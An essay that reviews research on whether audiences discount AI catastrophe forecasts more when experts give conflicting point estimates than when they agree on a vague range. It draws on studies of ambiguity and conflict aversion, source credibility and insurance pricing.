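# How audiences react to sharp disagreement among AI risk experts

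## Disagreement between experts and imprecision shared by experts

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often put a number on the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. That number is the catastrophe probability, and people in the industry usually call it p(doom). The numbers lie very far apart. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, began with two of them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, estimates 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies today's AI, believes the probability is effectively zero. (The post that Field cites for LeCun carries the label "P(doom) < 1%", so "zero" is a slight rounding.)

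The two men's views have not moved closer since. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%. Three weeks later, Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reported that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Other experts are divided too. When Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, their answers fell into two clusters, one treating future AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they cannot. Only about one in ten of those he emailed replied, so the survey can't reliably show how large each group is, but the split appeared repeatedly in his data.

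Experts can convey the same uncertainty by each giving a precise forecast that conflicts with the others, or by all saying that nobody knows and that the answer lies somewhere in a wide range. The question is whether the public and policymakers take AI risk forecasts less seriously when the uncertainty is presented as disagreement. The same question applies to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

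### Risk, ambiguity and conflict

Psychologists and economists who study decisions distinguish between risk, ambiguity and conflict. Under risk, people know the probability, as with a fair coin. Under ambiguity, the estimate is imprecise, as when two experts both say "between 1% and 30%". Under conflict, sources give estimates that cannot all be true, such as 1% from one expert and 30% from another.

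The distinction between risk and ambiguity owes much to *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Ellsberg asked readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and to choose between winning $100 if the ball drawn is red and winning $100 if it is black. Very often people choose red. When the bets change to $100 for "red or yellow" or $100 for "black or yellow", the same people often choose "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, which would make "red or yellow" more likely than "black or yellow". Both times, people take the bet whose odds are known, 30 in 90 for the first and 60 in 90 for the second. This preference for a known probability over an imprecise one is called ambiguity aversion.

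Ellsberg included conflict under ambiguity, writing that ambiguity may be high even when information is plentiful, "particularly where there is conflicting opinion and evidence". Later researchers separated the two. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, distinguished them by the number of messages required, since one vague message is enough to produce ambiguity but conflict takes at least two. Most research still treated the two as identical, however, according to *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* (2015).

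Disagreement between experts differs from imprecision shared by experts, since many people prefer shared imprecision even when both span the same range. This preference is called conflict aversion, and Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found evidence for it in three studies.

An experiment by Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, compares three situations. Participants played the head curator of a gallery who has inherited collections of 20 artworks, some of them possibly forgeries, and has hired pairs of experts to authenticate them. Under risk, both experts say that 10 of the 20 works are genuine. Under ambiguity, both say that between 8 and 12 are. Under conflict, one expert says 8 and the other says 12. The lowest and highest figures are the same under ambiguity and conflict, so these two conditions differ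 only in whether the experts agree.

### A matched pair of messages

Yampolskiy and LeCun are a vivid example but a poor test, because the shared range equivalent to their disagreement runs from about zero to 99%, which is hardly a forecast. Their near-certainty may also have a separate effect, since Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) found that people combining several opinions give extra weight to sources who express certainty. A milder pair of forecasts is a better test, and the discussion from here on uses one to represent the general case.

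| | Expert A says | Expert B says |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous message | between 1% and 30% | between 1% and 30% |
| Conflicting message | 1% | 30% |

If people react worse to conflicting estimates than to two experts who both say 15%, the cause could be the disagreement or simply that the conflicting estimates give them a much vaguer idea of the answer. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, separated these effects by giving two groups of participants the same range. One group read that two bloggers each put the chance of some outcome at 30% to 70%, and the other read that one blogger said 30% and the other 70%. The first, ambiguous message acts as the control because it conveys the same uncertainty about the answer without the disagreement.

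The ambiguous and conflicting versions of the 1% and 30% message have exactly the same total variance, by measures that Smithson set out in 2015. He measured ambiguity by how far each expert's own figures spread around that expert's average, and conflict by how far the experts' averages spread around the overall average. In both versions the midpoint is 15.5% and each end point lies 14.5 percentage points from it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the midpoint) is about 210. All of that variance lies within each expert's forecast in the ambiguous message, and between the experts' forecasts in the conflicting one.

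Ordinary people distinguish disagreement between experts from imprecision that experts share. Smithson showed 395 participants two different point estimates and two identical ranges, and 84.3% judged the point estimates to be more conflicting.

However, the design limits what any single result can prove. Because the total spread is fixed, experts who disagree must each be precise, so they sound surer of themselves than experts who share a range. A matched pair therefore shows the effect of replacing shared vagueness with disagreement, which is slightly different from the effect of adding disagreement alone. Someone who settles on a middle figure, such as 12%, also contradicts both experts in the conflicting version but neither in the ambiguous one. Zhu and colleagues point out that an audience may attribute a vague forecast to poor expertise or a lack of openness. So if trust is lower under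 conflict than under ambiguity, ambiguity may have lowered it too.

### How real AI forecasts mix the two

An expert can be precise or vague, and a group can agree or be divided. That gives four cases.

| | The group agrees | The group is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert is precise | Both say 15% | One says 1%, the other 30% |
| Each expert is vague | Both say 1–30% | One says 1–10%, the other 20–30% |

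The top left cell comes closest to risk, but two experts who both say 15% about an event without precedent do not know the odds the way a gambler knows the odds of a coin toss. AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Published forecasts of catastrophe usually mix disagreement with imprecision. In the list that Axios compiled, Yampolskiy gives a precise figure, 99.99%, and Elon Musk gives an approximate one, "around 20%". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a range of 10% to 25%, and Hinton gives 10% to 20%. LeCun offers no figure, only that catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, gave only a lower bound when he wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone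 within a decade at more than 10%.

Only some of these forecasts actually conflict, although others appear to. Hinton's range falls within Amodei's, and a true value of 15% would be consistent with both. Yet people tend to see conflict in such cases. In Smithson's comparisons, large majorities judged two nested ranges more conflicting than two identical ones, and 61.5% judged a nested pair more conflicting than a pair that merely overlapped. One explanation he considers is that people treat a difference in width as a disagreement in itself, because one expert is vaguer than the other.

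The experts are also not all forecasting the same thing. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger's figure is for doom within ten years, and the other figures on the list have no deadline. Two experts who give 5% and 25% may have answered different questions, in which case both could be right. However, this may not do much to reduce an audience's uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues define the uncertainty that conflict creates by what "the receiver believes cannot be true simultaneously", and a reader who sees only a list of names and percentages has little reason to suspect that the questions differed.

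### What it means to discount a forecast

Discounting means giving a forecast less weight in one's beliefs, choices or policy views because of how it is presented. This definition excludes much ordinary scepticism. After Hubinger posted his figure, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk urged her readers to distrust it and objected, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), that no data stood behind such numbers. Her objection is about evidence and would apply even if every expert had said 10%. Cases from the news show that people dismiss AI forecasts but rarely show whether disagreement was the cause, so much depends on experiments with matched messages.

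"Less weight" can mean four things. First, the audience may trust the sources less. Researchers call this a loss of source credibility, which is how honest and competent an audience judges a source to be. Zhu and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate the sources from 0 to 100. Second, the audience may lower its own estimate of the danger, which researchers can measure by asking for a best guess. Third, the forecast may leave people with a weaker preference or intention, so that they are less willing, say, to take a medicine or to change career over AI risk. Fourth, people may give less support to a policy, such as a treaty to slow AI development.

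Zhu and colleagues measured the third of these, strength of preference, by offering participants a choice between an uncertain option, such as a drug that two bloggers say helps 30% to 70% of patients, and an option with one exact probability. They then raised or lowered the exact figure until the participant no longer preferred either option. Someone who is indifferent between the uncertain drug and one that helps exactly 40% of patients has a strength of preference of 40%. A lower figure means the uncertainty put the person off more.

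These reactions often occur together. In 91.7% of cases in the art gallery experiment, participants hired the same pair of experts whose collection they chose to hang. Shou, Gulliver and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Investigation of Treatment Decisions under Ambiguity and Conflict*, asked 805 Australians about hypothetical COVID-19 treatments and found that conflicting information lowered their trust in the sources and their willingness to take the treatment.

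But preference and credibility can also diverge, and this matters more for AI risk because a catastrophe is a bad outcome and most experiments have tested good ones. When Smithson asked participants to judge a bad outcome in 1999, their preferences split almost evenly between conflicting and ambiguous sources, but they still rated the conflicting sources as less credible. A study that measured only preference would have found almost no effect of conflict.

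Disagreement can lower people's opinion of the experts while raising their estimate of the risk. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, studied judgments of environmental risks and found that people gave disproportionate weight to the higher estimate, particularly when the experts disagreed. In the conflicting message about AI, a reader who gives the two experts equal weight arrives at 15.5%, while a reader who gives the 30% forecast three times the weight of the 1% forecast arrives at almost 23%. The second reader may well think less of both experts for contradicting each other, yet be more frightened than if they had agreed on a range. Smithson and colleagues count both a reluctance to deal with conflicting sources and gloomier estimates as signs of conflict aversion. Such a reader would appear to discount the forecasts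 in a survey about the experts' credibility, but not in one about the size of the risk.

People can also support action on AI risk without believing that the risk is high. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He was less concerned than the institute's founder and did not know how worried he ought to be. With stakes this high, that uncertainty was his reason for joining, because cutting the probability of extinction by even 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of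 respondents must have agreed with both statements.

### Four views of what audiences do

If one expert says 1% and another says 30%, instead of both giving a range of 1% to 30%, do people discount the forecasts, and in which of these senses?

Suppose some experts put the risk from AI at 1% and others put it at 30%. On one view, open disagreement makes experts less credible, so people give less weight to anything they say. On a rival view, people move towards the worse forecast, so the danger looks larger to them. People may instead pool the forecasts into a single figure of around 15% and largely ignore the conflict. Or disagreement may let people keep the opinion they already had, since they can point to whichever forecast supports it.

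## The view that open disagreement costs experts their credibility

When two experts contradict each other, a listener may start to doubt the experts as well as the answer. In his 1999 studies of conflict aversion, Smithson found that people rated sources as less credible when they contradicted each other than when they agreed on something vague. In a plenary talk, Smithson (2026) repeated that laypeople have more trust in experts who are vague but agree than in experts who are precise but disagree.

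Smithson suggested two reasons. The first is that people treat contradiction as a sign of untrustworthy sources, a rule of thumb psychologists call the consistency heuristic. The reasoning behind it, as Zhu and colleagues explain, is that an event has only one true description, so if two sources give incompatible accounts, at least one must be wrong. The second is that listeners who hear two experts contradict each other must disagree with at least one of them, as well as put up with uncertainty. If the experts instead agree on a range, listeners still face uncertainty but can agree with both.

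Some loss of credibility is reasonable. Suppose a listener gives each of two independent experts a 60% chance of being right. The chance that both are right is then 36%, that only the first is right 24%, that only the second is right 24%, and that neither is right 16%. If the experts contradict each other, they can't both be right, so each expert's chance of being right falls to 24 out of the remaining 64, or 37.5%. Two experts who both say "between 1% and 30%" can both be right, so the listener has no such reason to trust them less. However, this calculation treats a forecast as simply right or wrong. Two forecasters who say 1% and 30% may each be giving an honest best guess from different evidence, and an audience could in principle allow for that.

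*How the public and scientists perceive advancement of knowledge* describes research in which participants judged what two new studies had added to existing knowledge. When the results conflicted strongly, a fair number answered that "we know less" than before. This is hard to defend, because new findings can at worst leave knowledge where it was. Pointing out that the studies might differ in sample size, or that another variable might explain the conflict, did not change people's answers.

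Experts who expect to lose credibility by disagreeing in public have a motive to hide their differences. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, cites Smithson's experiments in discussing why climate science communicators might be tempted to disguise disagreement, which opponents could use against them.

### Good outcomes and bad outcomes

Smithson's results are less straightforward when experts are forecasting something bad. In his second and third studies, people markedly preferred sources who agreed when the forecast was about a good outcome, but split almost evenly when it was about a bad one. When a bad outcome was very likely, or a good one very unlikely, they preferred sources who conflicted. One possible explanation is that people expecting bad news have something to gain from disagreement, because the gloomier expert may be wrong.

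The loss of credibility did not depend on the outcome in this way. AI catastrophe is an extremely bad outcome, so if Smithson's results apply here, people who hear one expert say 1% and another say 30% will think less of both than if the two had agreed on a range, but will be no more inclined to avoid their forecasts. The preference for conflict probably matters less here, because it appeared when the bad outcome was very likely, and few forecasters put the chance of catastrophe as high as Yampolskiy does.

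The result is also a difficulty for the credibility view. If people avoided conflicting sources only because they distrusted them, they should also have avoided them when the outcome was bad, since the distrust was still there. Something else must affect the choice, so evidence that experts lose credibility is not yet evidence that people give the forecast less weight when they make decisions.

In his third study, Smithson tested whether people who identify with one of the sources react differently. He found no evidence that identification changed their preferences or credibility ratings. If the same holds in the AI debate, where some readers already feel they belong to one camp, loyalty to one expert would not reduce the loss of credibility. But this is a null result from a single study, and loyalties in a laboratory are likely to be weaker than those people bring to a public controversy.

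### What two strangers lose by contradicting each other

Zhu and colleagues measured the loss and tested whether it causes the change in preference. In their first experiment, 100 adults from the United States and Britain imagined four decisions: whether to buy a new over-the-counter medicine, take a gamble with a $100 prize, invest in a newly listed company and buy new headphones. For every decision, half the participants read that the two bloggers both gave a range of 30% to 70%, and the other half read that one blogger said 30% and the other said 70%.

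Participants rated the agreeing bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 on average, and the conflicting bloggers' at 24. The gap was similar for the headphones (49 against 32) and the medicine (39 against 21). Each participant saw only one kind of message, so the lower ratings did not depend on a direct comparison. However, *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports aversion to conflict only when people chose between conflicting and ambiguous lotteries side by side.

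Zhu and colleagues measure strength of preference with what they call the matching probability task. The exact figure starts at 50%. It drops to 25%, halfway to zero, if the participant prefers the exact medicine, and rises to 75% if she prefers the uncertain one. If her choice eventually flips between two figures within five percentage points of each other, their midpoint is her matching probability. For example, someone who takes the exact medicine at 45% but the uncertain one at 40% has a matching probability of 42.5%.

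The midpoint of the bloggers' figures is 50%, so a participant who averaged them and did not mind uncertainty would score about 50%. Those who read the ambiguous messages scored 45% on average, and those who read the conflicting messages scored 38%. Imprecision alone thus lowered scores by about five points, and disagreement lowered them by about seven more.

Responses varied a lot around these averages. For the headphones, the median score was 47.5% in both groups, so the typical participant valued them equally whether or not the bloggers agreed. The mean was lower under conflict because some people reacted strongly. For the medicine, the median also fell, from 47.5% to 40%. But the task can't reliably identify which people react strongly. Zhu's *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty* compared it with two other measures of preference and found that all three were unreliable when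 people took them only once. Average matching probabilities were consistent across two sessions, so the task is still suitable for comparing groups.

Zhu and colleagues estimated that lower credibility accounted for 33% of the weaker preference. They used a mediation analysis, which examines how far the kind of message changes credibility and how far credibility in turn predicts preference. The share is smaller than one would expect if the credibility view were right. The estimate could be too low, because a single rating on a slider is a rough measure of trust. It could also be too high, because people who dislike an option for some other reason may give lower ratings to the bloggers who describe it.

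A participant with a low matching probability may also have turned the medicine down because they distrust both bloggers, or because they trust them and lean towards the lower figure. Both reactions lower the score when the outcome is good, but they would push it in opposite directions if the outcome were AI catastrophe. All four decisions that Zhu and colleagues tested involved good outcomes. They also chose 30% and 70% to avoid low probabilities, at which people often come to like ambiguity, but many catastrophe probabilities are low.

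### Whether credentials repair the damage

Two bloggers giving opinions about a medicine are a poor substitute for Hinton and LeCun, who have each won a Turing Award. People may distrust strangers who contradict each other but accept that distinguished experts can differ. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea in a second experiment, with 195 people and only the medicine scenario. They told some participants that both sources were doctors, told others that both were politicians, and gave the rest no information about the sources' profession. Each participant judged one ambiguous pair of messages and one conflicting pair, in random order.

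| Profession of both sources | Credibility when they agree on 30–70% | Credibility when one says 30%, the other 70% | Matching probability when they agree | Matching probability when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 49 | 38 | 42% | 36% |
| Doctors | 62 | 51 | 46% | 41% |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 | 36% | 31% |

Doctors started with more credibility than sources with no stated profession, but disagreement lowered both groups' credibility by about 11 points. Politicians lost nearly 16 points, although the differences between the three losses were not statistically significant.

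The second experiment also provides better evidence that credibility affects preference, because the researchers randomly assigned the profession each participant read about. People valued the same medicine more when the sources were doctors (43% on average) than when they were politicians (33%). Participants also felt less certain about the medicine under conflict (32 out of 100 on average) than under ambiguity (44). In Zhu and colleagues' model, conflict reduced the matching probability by 4.2 percentage points. About 2.5 of those points came through lower credibility, either directly or because people who trusted the sources less also felt less certain. That is nearly three fifths of the effect, compared with a third in the first experiment.

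In the second experiment, 36% of participants rated the conflicting sources at least as credible as the ambiguous ones. These participants were slightly more trusting in general, scoring 3.5 on a five-point scale against 3.3 for the rest, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that trusting people are less quick to suspect manipulation. Some of the 36% probably fell into this group by chance, since people's slider ratings vary from moment to moment. But if the true share is even roughly a third, average credibility can fall even though many people don't mind the disagreement at all.

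In a third experiment, with 240 people, Zhu and colleagues tried to restore the lost credibility. Participants first judged two sources who agreed on a range, knowing only the sources' names, and then judged two who conflicted. Half learned straight away that the conflicting sources were doctors, and rated them 49, compared with 54 for the agreeing sources. The other half first rated the conflicting sources 39, then raised this to 55 after learning that the sources were doctors, close to the 54 they had given the agreeing sources. Their matching probability also rose, from 38% to 42%, compared with 45% for the agreeing sources.

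Zhu and colleagues conclude that the late label eliminated the effect of conflict, and that the early one did less because people had to take in the profession and the contradiction at the same time. However, the conflicting sources were doctors and the agreeing sources were not, so their ratings could be equal even if disagreement still lowered the doctors' ratings as much as ever. The second experiment had already produced almost the same result without any repair, with conflicting doctors scoring 51 and agreeing sources of no stated profession scoring 49. The third experiment had no group that judged doctors who agreed. In the second experiment such doctors scored 62, well above conflicting doctors, so the likeliest explanation is that the title raised ratings as usual and disagreement still lowered them.

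The evidence that preference recovered is weak in any case. The data were ten times likelier if the two credibility ratings were equal than if they differed, but for the matching probabilities the ratio was only 2.6. The order was also fixed, with the ambiguous messages always first. And participants who give a rating, learn one new fact and then face the same question again can easily guess that the fact is supposed to matter. (Asking again without a new fact made no difference. The group that had known about the doctors from the start gave 49 and then 48.)

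News reports about AI risk usually give an expert's credentials along with the forecast, a format closer to the early label. On this evidence, calling both forecasters Turing Award winners would make people trust them more, but still less than if the two had agreed on a range.

### Disagreement in science news

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications on how the public reacts to uncertainty in science, with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants. Gustafson and Rice divided the uncertainty into four kinds: disagreement between experts or findings, numerical ranges and probabilities, acknowledged gaps in knowledge, and reminders that any finding may change. They counted an effect as negative if it made people believe the message less, find it less credible or become less willing to follow its advice.

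Disagreement had negative effects in 17 of the publications and positive effects in none. Ranges and probabilities had no negative effects, while admitting gaps in knowledge sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found something similar about ranges. Adding a numerical range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source.

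Much of this apparently strong support for the credibility view has another explanation. The experiments in the review compared uncertain messages with messages that contained no uncertainty. A reader who hears only that the risk is 30% will believe in a higher risk than one who also hears an expert say 1%, but the second reader need not think less of either expert. Gustafson and Rice make the related point that people often judge by a weighted average of expert opinion, which a dissenter changes. Some of the "negative effects" may therefore come from people sensibly taking new evidence into account. The smaller experiments by Smithson and by Zhu and colleagues are better evidence on this question because their matched pairs rule out that explanation.

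The claim that disagreement never helps also depends on which experiments the review included. Gustafson and Rice left out studies that spread the uncertainty over several messages. One such study they mention, by Jensen and Hurley, found that uncertainty about dioxin in sewage sludge made scientists seem less credible, while uncertainty about returning grey wolves to populated areas made them seem more credible. Conflicting AI forecasts also often reach people over several messages, in separate articles days or weeks apart.

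The subject also affects how people react to a single message. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. They later reported in their review that disagreement had some negative effects on the topic of climate change, but none on the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. The study doesn't show which of these three topics AI risk most resembles.

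More recent statistical reviews are stronger evidence against the credibility view. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that disagreement made attitudes slightly more negative, by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no effect on credibility. Technical uncertainty, which includes numerical ranges, worsened attitudes by a similar amount, 0.15, contradicting the earlier finding that ranges do no harm. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of their 28 studies had null results. However, they studied uncertainty in general, so their average could hide an effect specific to disagreement.

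In the first experiment by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, disagreement lowered credibility by about 0.8 standard deviations. The choice of comparison message can't easily explain the difference. Vagueness can also lower a source's credibility, so disagreement should appear more damaging when compared with a message with no uncertainty than when compared with a vague one.

A likelier explanation is that Zhu and colleagues' participants saw only two strangers' names and two numbers, so they had almost nothing besides the contradiction by which to judge the strangers. A news article also describes the research and the people who did it, and the disagreement may take up only one sentence. If that is right, conflicting catastrophe probabilities will damage credibility most when they appear as a bare list of names and percentages, like the one Axios compiled, and much less in a long article that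 explains why each expert holds their view.

Disagreement has a more consistent effect on how uncertain the science appears. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people usually see a finding as more uncertain when experts dispute it, though there are exceptions. People can think a question is unsettled without thinking the experts studying it are incompetent or dishonest, and in the case of AI risk they would be right to think it unsettled.

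### Which expert loses credibility

Zhu and colleagues asked participants for a single rating of how credible "the sources" were, so a fall from 41 to 24 could mean that people trusted both bloggers less, or that they still trusted one and dismissed the other. The rating also doesn't separate honesty from competence, because people in a pilot study answered questions about those qualities in much the same way.

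van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, came closer to identifying who loses. They wrote 16 short news articles based on real headlines from *Nature* and *Science*. In each one a scientist presented a finding and another person called it debatable, without giving reasons. The researchers varied whether this dissenter worked in the relevant field and whether he or she had a vested interest. One dissenter, for example, was a biomedical scientist at a university in some versions and at a maker of weight loss pills in others. The three experiments involved 105 Australian students, 110 people recruited online from 22 countries and 105 other Australians.

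In all three groups, people trusted the original scientist less when the dissenter was an expert in the same field. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students rated their trust at 5.8 when the dissenter had relevant expertise and 6.5 when the dissenter did not. The differences in the other two groups were about half a point. Participants also believed the finding less when the dissenter was an expert. The effect of expertise on trust appeared only among participants who did better on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning.

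Learning that the dissenter had a vested interest made much less difference. It restored a little of the students' trust in the original scientist (6.3 against 6.1) but had no overall effect on trust in the other two groups. This may be partly because people sometimes missed it. In the third experiment, they correctly identified whether the dissenter had the right expertise for about 14 of the 16 articles, and whether the dissenter had a vested interest for about 12.

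Only the third experiment measured trust in the dissenter. Dissenters with relevant expertise scored 5.5, compared with 6.6 for the scientists they contradicted, and dissenters from another field scored 3.4. People evidently trusted the scientist who had presented the finding more than the person who had merely called it debatable. Every article contained a dissenter, though, so the experiments can't show how much people would have trusted the original scientist without one.

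A story in which one researcher warns of catastrophe and a sceptic gets a sentence at the end is fairly similar to these articles. If readers react to it in the same way, the sceptic will lose more credibility than the researcher, and the researcher will lose more if the sceptic also works on AI than if the sceptic doesn't. A list of forecasts is less similar, because it doesn't present one expert's view first and another expert as the dissenter.

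Participants in the third experiment also trusted dissenters with a vested interest less than those without one (4.0 versus 5.0), but this did not increase their trust in the scientists the dissenters contradicted. Telling readers that Amodei runs an AI company might therefore lower their trust in his forecast without raising their trust in the experts who disagree with him.

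## The view that disagreement moves people towards the worse forecast

Someone who has lost confidence in two disagreeing experts still has to decide what to do, and may plan for the worse forecast as a precaution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes against floods, and each damaged home would cost it $100,000. One forecaster puts each home's annual chance of damage at 0.5% and another puts it at 2%. If the insurer charges $500 a home, based on the first forecast, it collects $500,000 a year, but it can expect to pay out $2 million if the second forecast is right. If it charges $2,000 and the first forecast is right, it mainly risks losing customers. The insurer can prefer the higher price without trusting the second forecaster or thinking 2% is the more likely figure.

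People who hear that the risk from AI is 1% or 30% may likewise prepare for 30%. A simple formula describes the reaction:

estimate = w × highest forecast + (1 − w) × lowest forecast

The weight w on the higher forecast lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, forecasts of 1% and 30% give the midpoint, 15.5%. At 0.7, they give 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 1%, or 21.3%, so the higher forecast has more influence. Raising it from 30% to 40% would then raise the listener's estimate by seven percentage points, while raising the lower forecast from 1% to 11% would raise the estimate by three.

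The formula also works when experts agree on a range, with the two ends of the range in place of the two forecasts. If w were 0.7 in both cases, people would be reacting to uncertainty in general. Disagreement itself moves people towards the worse forecast only if w is higher when experts conflict than when they agree on a range.

### Two studies of the same pollution

Smithson and colleagues cite the economist Kip Viscusi for evidence that conflict makes people's estimates more pessimistic. In his work on environmental risks, people gave too much weight to the higher assessment, whether it came from government or industry, a reaction he called alarmist. He and Chesson later found evidence that people may react this way because they feel they must choose one of the conflicting estimates and see the most conservative one as the prudent choice.

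In an earlier survey, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) asked 646 adults from the area around Greensboro, North Carolina, to imagine moving to a place where the environment carried a risk of nerve disease or lymph cancer. Respondents read about two studies that put the risk at different levels. The researchers also told them that the risk was lower than where they lived, so that the move would not alarm them.

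People's judgments of the risk depended on more than the average of the two studies. They judged the risk to be higher when the evidence was more ambiguous, when the worse study was presented last (even though the order meant nothing) and when the worse study was more recent. These effects were modest for the typical respondent, but some people relied only on the worse figure and others only on the better one.

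An average can hide differences between people. If people who hear forecasts of 1% and 30% give an average estimate of 21.3%, they may all have given the worse forecast a weight of 0.7, but the average would be the same if 40% of them believed the 30% forecast and everyone else took the midpoint. Cameron (2005), in *Updating subjective risks in the presence of conflicting information*, tested alarmism against alternatives on the subject of climate change. The alternatives included Bayesian updating, the textbook rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. She found that the source and nature of the information could affect different parts of the population differently, so a single w probably doesn't describe the whole public.

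However, *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* counts Cameron and Viscusi among the researchers who treated conflict as identical to ambiguity. People who lean towards the worse of two conflicting studies might lean just as far towards the worse end of a range that both studies agreed on. The insurance studies tested this directly.

### What insurers charge when forecasters disagree

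In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries. They set higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and higher still when the uncertainty came from disagreement rather than imprecision. Because actuaries price risks for a living, the result is good evidence that expertise doesn't remove the effect.

The American follow-up had less clear results. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked 80 people who worked for insurance companies, nearly two thirds of them actuaries, to price cover for 1,000 homes. Each damaged home would mean a loss of $100,000. Participants were given forecasts from two risk-modelling firms, which either both put the annual chance of damage at 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one saying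 0.5% and the other 2%. Each participant priced cover for a house fire, a flood and a hurricane, with a different kind of forecast for each.

The table gives the average annual premium for a one-year contract, before administrative costs. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
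|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Compared with the shared range, conflict raised premiums by 8.5% for floods and 13.9% for hurricanes but lowered them by 8.3% for fires. Only the fall for fires was statistically significant, and it was larger, at 29%, for 20-year contracts. Over all three hazards, the premium was 4.5% higher under conflict, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

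Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers may react differently to hazards that can cause catastrophic losses. Hurricanes and floods made up 22 of the 25 costliest insured disasters between 1970 and 2010, and the experiment took place in 2008, three years after Hurricane Katrina. If they are right, reactions to disagreement about AI catastrophe should resemble those for hurricanes more than those for house fires. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the increases for floods and hurricanes, which it most needs to explain, may not be real.

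The data also count against one explanation of why conflict would make people cautious. Cabantous and colleagues reasoned that insurers who doubted the forecasting firms might protect themselves by giving more weight to the higher forecast. But doubt was greatest for fire, the one hazard for which conflict lowered the price. Every insurer rated the firms competent when both put the chance of a fire at 1%, compared with 79% when the firms gave a shared range and 60% when they conflicted. For hurricanes, the share was 66% when the firms agreed on 1% and 69% when they conflicted.

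The insurers seem to have expected forecasters to agree about fires but not about hurricanes. 72% found it unusual that the fire estimates conflicted, and 52% found it unusual that two firms both gave exactly 1% for hurricanes. Insurers hold long records of house fires, whereas hurricane forecasts depend on the choice of climate model, so two competent firms can easily differ.

### How much weight the worse forecast received

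Premiums were 30% higher when the firms conflicted than when they both said 1%, but most of this increase reflects a higher average forecast rather than caution. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who just averaged the two forecasts would expect to pay out 25% more than at 1%. Cabantous and colleagues allowed for this in a second analysis and still found that uncertainty raised premiums. But they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250, so they overstated the insurers' extra caution by $125 a home.

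The premiums also allow a rough estimate of w. Insurers charged more than they expected to pay in claims. When both firms agreed on 1%, expected claims were $1,000 a home and insurers charged $1,281, a markup of 28%. Under conflict the average premium was $1,668, or $1,302 without the same markup. Expected claims are $500 at 0.5% and $2,000 at 2%, so $1,302 implies a w of 0.53. Without the markup adjustment, w would be 0.78. For the shared range, the adjusted calculation gives 0.50. These estimates suggest that insurers gave the high and low figures nearly equal weight in both cases.

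The medians suggest the opposite. The median premium was $1,000 when both firms said 1%, $1,500 for the shared range and $1,925 under conflict. Since the first figure contains no markup, the other two imply weights of 0.67 and 0.95. By this measure, the typical insurer facing a conflict charged almost as if the worse forecast were true. The median can be this far above the average if a large group prices at or near the 2% figure and the rest go much lower, which would fit Viscusi's finding that some people respond only to the extremes. But with 80 participants, neither estimate of w is precise, and Cabantous and colleagues ran their significance tests on averages.

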